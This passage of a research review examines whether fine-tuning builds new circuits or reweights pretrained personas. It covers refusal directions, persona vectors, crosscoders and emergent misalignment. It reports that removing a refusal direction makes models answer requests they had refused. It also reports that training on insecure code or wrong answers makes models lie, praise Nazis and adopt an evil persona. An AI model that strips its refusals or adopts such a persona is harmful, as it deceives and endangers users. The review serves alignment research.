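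In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. (Lee was also an author of this paper.) They set only the toxic neurons of an untrained model to the average activations that they had after DPO. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have produced most of DPO's effect. The researchers tried it with the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, and scored toxicity with a different classifier:

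| Model | Before DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |

Even in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, the toxic neurons explained only about a quarter of DPO's effect. DPO had slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs, so that a little over half of them contributed less to the toxic direction than before and the rest contributed more.

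Yang and colleagues then took all the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO and set them to their post-DPO activations. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. The result is partly due to their choice of neurons, since they left out those that contributed more to toxicity after DPO. But it supports their view that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons.

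The two papers agree that the toxic value vectors survive almost unchanged, but disagree about what keeps the model from writing toxic text. Neither describes the change as a wrapper, meaning a small addition in one place. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change out because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which may favor many small changes over one large one. If so, someone looking for a handful of safety neurons would miss most of what DPO changed. These experiments only measured how the model continued text, so training a model to refuse requests could work differently.

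### New connections for arithmetic

Pretrained computations may have been more likely to survive in the entity-tracking study because Llama could already do the task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which the base models did badly in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. For example, LoRA fine-tuning raised Pythia 1.4B's accuracy from 18 to about 80 percent on addition and subtraction of numbers up to 300, and from 16 to 93 percent on continuing number sequences.

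At several points during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components affected the output, and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit. The connections in the circuit changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same. They found the same general pattern with full fine-tuning and in two other models, and concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits largely by reconnecting existing components.

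The comparison between connections and components is less informative than it seems, because a component normally stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. A component that lost five of its ten connections and gained five others would count as ten changed connections and no changed components. A connection near the 5 percent cutoff could also enter or leave the circuit after a small change in its estimated effect.

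One of their experiments suggests that the changed connections matter, because the layers containing them were useful places to train. Giving extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose connections had changed most produced 82.7 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 77.5 percent for giving the same capacity to five random layers.

It is less clear that the new connections carry out a new computation. Unlike Prakash and colleagues, Wang and colleagues didn't test what each part of the circuit did before and after fine-tuning. The prompts may also partly explain the base models' low scores, since they asked for only the final answer and base models often ignore such instructions. Still, fine-tuning probably built more new computation here than in the entity-tracking study, because the models started out much worse and trained directly on the task.

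### Following a user's hint

Most of these studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show which stage of post-training changed it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed one behavior through several stages. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Researchers often attribute this to training with human feedback, because people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

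The researchers found that a few attention heads were largely responsible for the switched answers. In three models, resetting eight heads to their no-hint outputs reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. The same heads also responded to other misleading hints, such as an irrelevant fact about a wrong answer.

Most of the base models also followed hints when the questions were in plain text. In chat format, they rarely answered correctly to begin with, so they had few right answers to abandon and only looked resistant to hints. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. After this, the model followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

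Researchers copied some of the heads' weights from the base model into the assistant to see whether post-training had changed the heads themselves. These weights control what a head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream. The assistant followed hints about as often as before. However, the heads still received inputs from the assistant's other layers, so those layers may be the cause of any difference.

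Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the final stage of post-training, made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. An attention pattern specifies how much each head attends to each earlier token. The swap moved each version 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's sensitivity to a suggested answer.

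In one of the two models, some random sets of layers had nearly as large an effect, but those sets included the layer with the head most important for passing on the hint. Among random sets that excluded the layers with the main heads, none moved either model by more than 30 percent.

So reinforcement learning seems to have changed how strongly these models use an existing circuit. Similarly, it may mostly teach a thinking model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already carry out. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training didn't build this circuit. They accept that it may have changed other parts of the network, and the swap leaves about a third of the difference unexplained.

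### Whether survival rules out a new circuit

A test that finds the old computation doesn't rule out a new one beside it. Jain and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. They used it to make a network that counted a's by attending only to a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's at several learning rates, using strings that offered no shortcut:

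- **At a rate of 0.001**, the network went on attending to a's and didn't learn to count b's.
- **At 0.01**, it learned to attend to b's but also continued to attend to a's. Jain and colleagues could later revive the old skill with very small training steps.
- **At 0.1**, it counted b's perfectly and could no longer count a's, and the same kind of training did not bring the old skill back.

At the middle learning rate, the network kept the old skill and also learned to attend to b's, which its original program had ignored. Someone who tested only for the old skill would have found it and might have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had added only a wrapper. When the training data allowed a shortcut, the network did not learn to attend to b's at that learning rate. What fine-tuning builds therefore depends on how strongly developers train and on whether the network can fit the training data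 without building anything new.

For large models, it is hard to know in advance which shortcuts the training data allows. A more direct test would be to remove the old computation from the fine-tuned model and see whether the new skill still works. In the counting network, this would mean blocking attention to a's. If the network were only adding one to the number of a's, its answers should become wrong even on strings where the correlation holds. If it still counted b's correctly, it must have a separate way of doing so.

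In a language model, a failure would be harder to interpret because the old and new skills might share components that many other tasks also need. Success would be clearer evidence that the new skill doesn't depend on the old one, but researchers would still have to check that the base model didn't already have another circuit for the new skill.

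## Whether the directions for refusal and character traits predate fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mostly reweights personas learned in pretraining, the directions that control an assistant's refusals and character traits should already exist in the base model. Researchers test this by finding a direction in the base or fine-tuned model and adding it to, or removing it from, the other. So far the evidence is more mixed for refusal than for traits such as rudeness or flattery.

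### A direction that controls refusal

Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. For refusal, they choose one layer and token position and subtract a model's average activations on harmless requests ($h^-$) from its average activations on harmful ones ($h^+$):

$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Properties that are about equally common in both sets, such as polite wording, mostly cancel out. The rest stay in $v$, including the model's readiness to refuse but also the subject matter of the requests.

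In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that caused refusals of harmless requests when added and suppressed refusals of harmful ones when removed. The models' other abilities hardly changed, so removing the direction probably hadn't just damaged the models.

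Refusal looks like a simple control over abilities that safety training left in place. Changing a single dimension out of thousands was enough to get answers the models had been refusing to give, so they could evidently still write them. But the computation behind this control may be complex, with many layers helping to detect whether a request is harmful and then passing on the result along one direction.

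The test also can't show where the direction came from, because the researchers found and tested it in the same fine-tuned models. An appendix to the paper gives weak evidence that the direction predates fine-tuning, because base models' activations already vary along it. This doesn't show whether base models use it to refuse anything.

### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48 percent on average and the chat models 90 percent. Both refused only about 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

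In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to over 88 percent, and ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that these models already used.

Both models appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may contain its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen 2's had included synthetic text and instruction data. If Qwen 1.5's developers also included such data, the refusal direction in its base model would predate fine-tuning only because they had moved part of fine-tuning into pretraining.

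For this reason they also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT. It too refused about half of the harmful requests, but usually in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, though the base model's own direction often made it claim it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing a direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when they removed its own direction, but not when they removed the base model's.

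Fine-tuning therefore seems to have done more to LLaMA 1 than strengthen an existing mechanism. The difference might also come from LLaMA 1 being a weaker model, since it sometimes just repeated the request. In a further test reported below the post, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests, but it refused all of them once the prompt described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. The exact refusal rate of a base model means little because it depends so much on the prompt and on what counts as a refusal.

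One reader suggested that the base models were predicting what a speaker labeled "assistant" would do, and that they would probably refuse less often if the label were "henchman". This fits the persona selection model, but the experiments didn't test it by varying the label.

### Taking the base model's direction forward

Kissane and colleagues mostly took directions from chat models and used them in base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead found a refusal direction in each base model and tested whether it could control refusals after post-training. This table shows how often each assistant refused. SFT marks a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

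| Assistant | Test | No change | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
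| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction mostly failed to control refusal in Llama Instruct and Gemma. In the Llama models it was also nearly at right angles to the later directions, with a very low cosine. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They count Qwen as another failure, but removing the base direction cut its refusals from 85 to 13 percent, which suggests that the old direction still mattered there. Adding it may have worked less well because they added each vector at its original length, whereas removing a direction depends only on where it points.

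The low cosine in Llama is also open to question. The most effective token position was chosen separately for each model, and it was different in all three Llama models. Some of the disagreement may come from that. Position can't explain the result in Gemma, where the same layer and position were used in both versions and the base direction still transferred badly.

A more basic problem is that the Llama base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, and removing its "refusal direction" only lowered this to 17 percent. In a model that refuses so rarely, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests may mainly reflect what the requests are about.

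A simple example shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a base model has a direction $u$ for harmful subject matter and an unrelated direction $r$ that makes it write refusals. Harmful requests activate $u$ but hardly ever $r$, so the difference of means is roughly $u$. Fine-tuning then makes harmful requests activate $r$ strongly, and the difference becomes $u + 5r$. If $u$ and $r$ are at right angles and have length 1, the cosine between the old and new differences is

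$$\frac{u \cdot (u + 5r)}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert u + 5r \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.2$$

The new direction would work in the base model, because $r$ already produced refusals there, but the old direction would not work in the assistant, because it contains almost no $r$. Both directions would still have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning would only have strengthened the connection from one to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened in Llama or Gemma, but it would reconcile the two studies. This possibility also means that a low cosine between two refusal directions is not good evidence that fine-tuning created one of them.

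### Truth and facts

Du and colleagues used similar methods to study a direction for whether a statement is true, and found that post-training barely changed it. A probe built from the Llama base model's activations classified the Instruct model's activations on statements about cities with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe built from the Instruct model's own activations. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as effectively as using the Instruct model's own direction.

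Factual knowledge showed a third pattern. They copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into a prompt with a false one, to find the tokens and layers where this changed the verdict. These were nearly identical before and after post-training. Copying from the base model into the assistant almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. The assistant could use the base model's representations of facts, but seems to have developed some of its own that the base model couldn't use.

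The refusal direction transfers better from the assistant to the base model than from the base model to the assistant. A base model gets much more practice at telling true statements from false ones than at declining requests, so it makes sense that post-training changed refusal more.

### Several kinds of refusal

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in chat models, including refusals of harmful content, incomplete questions, requests for abilities the model lacks, and requests that treat it as human. Pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles.

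Adding any of the refusal directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including how often it wrongly refused harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the other categories. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and more specialized features for particular subjects and styles.

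*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two related findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. A jailbroken model could stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful. This supports the distinction between $u$ and $r$ in the example above, though it doesn't show which came first.

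These findings make it harder to answer whether "the" refusal direction predates fine-tuning. A base model might have the common core but lack the specialized features, or it might have learned some kinds of refusal and not others. LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence look like an example of the second possibility. Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results don't show which parts predate fine-tuning.

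Refusal may also depend on which character the model is writing as. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two chat models, Llama and Qwen, toward a compliant persona. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97 percent to 2 percent, but more than half of its replies to harmful requests became incoherent. The compliant direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only about −0.2 in Llama and −0.3 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed.

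They argue that the model still recognizes that it should refuse, but the persona blocks the refusal in late layers. Removing the compliant direction restored Llama's refusals almost completely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test. That brought refusals back to 86 percent, while removing a random direction there left them at 2 percent.

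### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers keep the coherent ones that clearly show the requested behavior. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of replies.

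Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that these vectors use concepts from pretraining. First, prompts and fine-tuning data both shift a model along the same vectors, so fine-tuning seems to change something that a prompt can also change. Second, the vectors break down into smaller sparse-autoencoder features that respond to pretraining text. The evil vector, for example, includes features for insults and psychological manipulation. But Chen and colleagues developed the method on models that had already had post-training, so their work doesn't show when the vectors formed.

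In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a fictional man called Alex as, for instance, cruel or kind, and then had the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet.

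To compare checkpoints fairly, they scaled each push to the size of the model's activations, which changes a good deal during pretraining:

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the push as a fraction of it.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. The evil vector was about as effective after 12 billion tokens as it ever became, while the humor vector was barely usable even at the end of pretraining. The vectors may have formed earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherent text. Vectors from very early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, though those from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

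### How similar the early vectors are

The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is still far more similar than chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But pretraining clearly kept changing the vectors. For example, the evil texts the model wrote became more sadistic, and the sycophantic ones became more direct.

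They found the evil vector in three ways, using descriptions of a character, dialogues and stories. These vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although all three came from the same fully pretrained model, so a cosine of 0.3 also looks less low by comparison. Each vector also made the model more evil in the other settings, raising its score by about 10 to 13 points on average, from 1.6 out of 100. As with refusal, many different directions seem to have similar effects.

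Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions from pretraining and only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Their evidence for inheritance is good but incomplete, because they tested adding the vectors but not removing them, and adding is the easier test to pass. Suppose an assistant's trait depends on direction $r$, and a vector $v$ from pretraining has cosine $c$ with it. Adding $v$ with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along $r$, so a cosine of 0.3 still gives 30 percent of the full effect. Removing $v$ from an activation that points along $r$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of the component along $r$, or 91 percent.

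Adding the base model's refusal direction to the supervised fine-tuned Llama made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing that direction had no effect on its refusals of harmful ones. A researcher who had only tried adding it would have concluded that the fine-tuned model had inherited the base model's refusal direction. To check for the same problem with persona vectors, researchers could train a model to be sycophantic, remove the base model's sycophancy vector and see whether the sycophancy disappears.

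### Which stage suppresses which trait

OLMo-3's developers released versions from after each stage of post-training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer each version with the same base-model vectors:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** weakened the effect of the impolite vector. The evil, sycophantic and humorous vectors became more effective.
- **DPO** weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and accounted for most of the suppression overall.
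- **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** made little further difference.

These results fit what each stage trains on. The example conversations in supervised fine-tuning are polite, so they directly train the model against rudeness, but they may include few situations where a model would be likely to give an evil or flattering reply. DPO's training data marks some replies as worse than others. In the work on toxic text, DPO left the toxic value vectors in place but made the model much less likely to write such text.

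"Suppression" here refers to how much a push along the vector changed the assistant's replies, not how often the assistant showed the trait without a push. A trait could become rarer without becoming harder to steer toward, or the reverse.

Results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint, from 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining, already contained usable vectors. But vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the finished assistant, while vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from the same period mostly still worked. A direction that exists early in pretraining therefore may not control the trait after post-training.

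Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, studied emotion using short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote without emotion words. One scene describes a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Probes perfectly separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones in three base models and in their instruction-tuned versions. This shows that the information was available before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the models used it to portray characters.

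### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors represent single traits. Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction, the Assistant Axis, that represents how assistant-like a model's current character is. The Assistant lies near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. Some conversations, particularly emotional ones, can also move a model away from the Assistant's end, and its behavior then becomes less assistant-like.

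According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. They take this as direct evidence that post-training selects a region in an existing space of characters. The finding is good evidence that the axis predates post-training, but it is weaker evidence that the Assistant character does, because even a completely new character's activations would have some position along the axis. To show that the character also predates post-training, researchers would need to find that the axis and other pretrained directions account for most of what distinguishes it.

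The Assistant Axis also does not capture some important assistant behaviors, including refusal. Zhong and Li measured its cosine with the refusal direction as −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. A model could strongly adopt the assistant persona and still refuse either often or rarely. Finding the axis in a base model therefore provides very little evidence about where that model's refusals will come from.

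### Looking for features that are new

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has named. Autoencoders trained on base models also work on post-trained models, which suggests that most of the features they learned remain useful after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still add new concepts, because a new concept may be a new combination of old features. In a follow-up study of the refusal direction, Kissane and colleagues found that what these autoencoders learn depends heavily on the text they are trained on.

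A crosscoder compares the two models directly. It reads both models' activations on the same text and learns one list of features for the pair. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ at each token but two directions, one for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If both directions have a similar length, the models share the feature. If the base model's direction is close to zero in length, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. In principle, comparing lengths also helps identify shared features that fine-tuning has rotated, since their directions can differ between the two models.

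Early crosscoders made too many features look new. To keep the explanations simple, their training added a penalty on the strength of each feature times the combined length of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is present and its true length in one of the models is $b$. The crosscoder chooses a length $n$ to minimize $(b - n)^2 + \lambda n$, which gives

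$$n = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8. If its length in the base model is 0.2, it shrinks to zero there. Fine-tuning has then reweighted an existing feature, making it five times as strong, but in the crosscoder's results it appears to have created a new one.

The penalty can also split one shared feature into two. A feature with length 1 in both models adds $1 + 1$ to the penalty, and so does a pair of features that always occur together, one for each model. Because the penalty is the same, the crosscoder may learn a base-only feature and a chat-only feature in place of one that both models share.

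Minder and colleagues (2025) identified both problems and reduced them by limiting how many features could be active at once, so that a split pair takes two of the available places while a shared feature takes one. They estimated that less than 1 percent of features were specific to the chat model they studied, Gemma 2 2B. Several of these features responded to different reasons for refusing. This finding is compatible with the refusal direction that Kissane and colleagues found in a larger Gemma base model, since fine-tuning could build new features that recognize when to refuse and connect them to a refusal mechanism from pretraining.

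Even a small share of features could have a large effect on behavior, however. In a dictionary of 70,000 features, 1 percent would be 700. A few features that are active in every conversation could affect an assistant's behavior more than thousands that respond to particular place names.

### Old features may be easier to find

Marks and colleagues also worry that their evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a network learns during post-training. Pretrained features often match concepts that people write about, and researchers can search an enormous body of text for examples of them. A feature that helps only with some aspect of post-training might match no familiar concept. Researchers would then find mostly pretrained features, even if post-training had also created new ones.

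The bias could be large. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, of which 2,000 are new. If researchers can identify half of the old features but only 5 percent of the new ones, they will find 4,000 old features and 100 new ones. New features would make up 20 percent of the model's features but only 2.4 percent of those found. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.

Persona vectors are especially prone to this bias because researchers choose the traits in advance. Evil, flattery, rudeness and humor are all common in stories and online arguments, so it is not surprising that a base model represents them early. Crosscoders are less prone to it because they don't need a list of traits, but researchers still have to work out what each chat-specific feature does, and may set aside those they can't interpret.

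Researchers could estimate the bias by fine-tuning a model on something they know it never learned, such as a made-up notation with its own rules, and checking how much of the new computation their methods find. If a crosscoder missed most of it, an estimate of less than 1 percent from the same kind of crosscoder would mean very little.

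## Whether training on harmful data turns up an existing character

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. On the selection view, it happens because fine-tuning shifts the model toward a malicious character learned in pretraining. Emergent misalignment is a good test of that view because the training data contain no examples of these behaviors.

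### Insecure code and eight questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then gave the model eight prompts unrelated to code. In one, the user asked how to make money quickly. In others, the user offered to grant the model a wish or just said they felt bored. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

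The rates varied widely between models. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o, 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

Of the two main controls, one used replies with secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a class. Neither control produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The second is more informative, because the selection view predicts that requested insecure code will have no such side effects.

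### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) present a general method much like the second control. Developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait in the training examples, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. In one demonstration, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the examples, GPT-4.1 often wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

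Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code or on examples of cheating at tasks. It also worked for a dataset that otherwise causes some misalignment even though the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case, the models still learned the narrow habit. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a placebo that resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection.

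Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. This explanation fits the selection view but doesn't depend on it, because inoculation worked just as well at suppressing Spanish, which is a habit rather than a character.

Some later results are harder to explain by selection alone, under which training on requested insecure code should leave the Assistant's character unchanged. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose. Inoculated models also gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning.

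*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain which prompts bring the bad behavior back. The behavior returned more strongly when a prompt's activations were closer to those of the inoculation context, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. Fine-tuning apparently taught these models to behave badly in a certain kind of context, which requires something in the network to detect that context.

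### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. At OpenAI, they had found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text, then searched for the features responsible:

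1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of these to see which ones caused misaligned answers.
3. They examined the ten strongest by reading the text that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed misaligned answers. The feature also distinguished all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

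Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and one of these features, which responds to sarcasm in fiction, was also more active in them. This supports the selection view, since a person who gives obviously bad advice is probably joking.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, so it received only scores and had no malicious text to imitate. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their private reasoning. Because a score carries little information, training more likely drew on an existing character than built one from scratch.

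The search could not have settled whether fine-tuning had also built something new, because the researchers had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text.

Misaligned models can recover quickly on ordinary questions, but this is poor evidence that the harmful behavior is gone. After 35 steps of training on secure code, only 0.1 percent of the test answers from Wang and colleagues' model were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training replies. Dubiński and colleagues found that even 10,000 examples of good behavior did not prevent misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the coding data.

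### Training on stories about villains

If a model learned its harmful characters in pretraining, it should be possible to find the kind of text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this with four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers then selected 126 features that the training had shifted and whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of these features caused misalignment in the original models.

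The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Steering almost never had this effect with features chosen at random from those that had shifted most.

Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web pages for those that activated the harmful features most. They found fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data are secret, so these pages show only what kind of text the models could have learned the features from.

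Training on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment. The researchers cleaned up the human-written text, matched each document with a suitable user request and fine-tuned the models on the pairs. At most 4.6 percent of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32 percent of that model's answers were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was instead trained on new exchanges that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent incoherent. Exchanges based on random documents produced 4.0 percent with the same training settings, so the villainous content contributed more than half of the effect.

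The result with human-written text is compatible with selection, because a page about a villain is weak evidence that its author is one. Most people who write about villains on fan sites are ordinary fans. When an assistant gives a user villainous advice, that is much stronger evidence about the assistant's own character. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that synthetic exchanges point to this persona efficiently. A simpler possible explanation is that training on web pages mainly made the models incoherent, because web pages are a poor model for chat replies.

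Human-written text has caused misalignment in other experiments. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. The upvoted result is hard to explain as selection of an existing character, because a good chemistry answer gives little evidence of malice. It fits better with the idea that further training of almost any kind can damage earlier safety training.

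### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same code

Drake and Eberstadt asked whether the training method affects which solution a network finds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. The difference appeared across several training runs and when they started from the base model.

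They then computed a persona direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. To see whether fine-tuning had moved the model along it, they measured the cosine between this direction and the overall change in activations:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
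| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

(The LoRA misalignment rates in the table come from one run at each rank, which is why rank 32 differs from the 3.4 percent above.)

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so it relies on the existing persona instead, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the circuit. If so, whether the same data reweights a persona or builds a new circuit can depend on the fine-tuning method.

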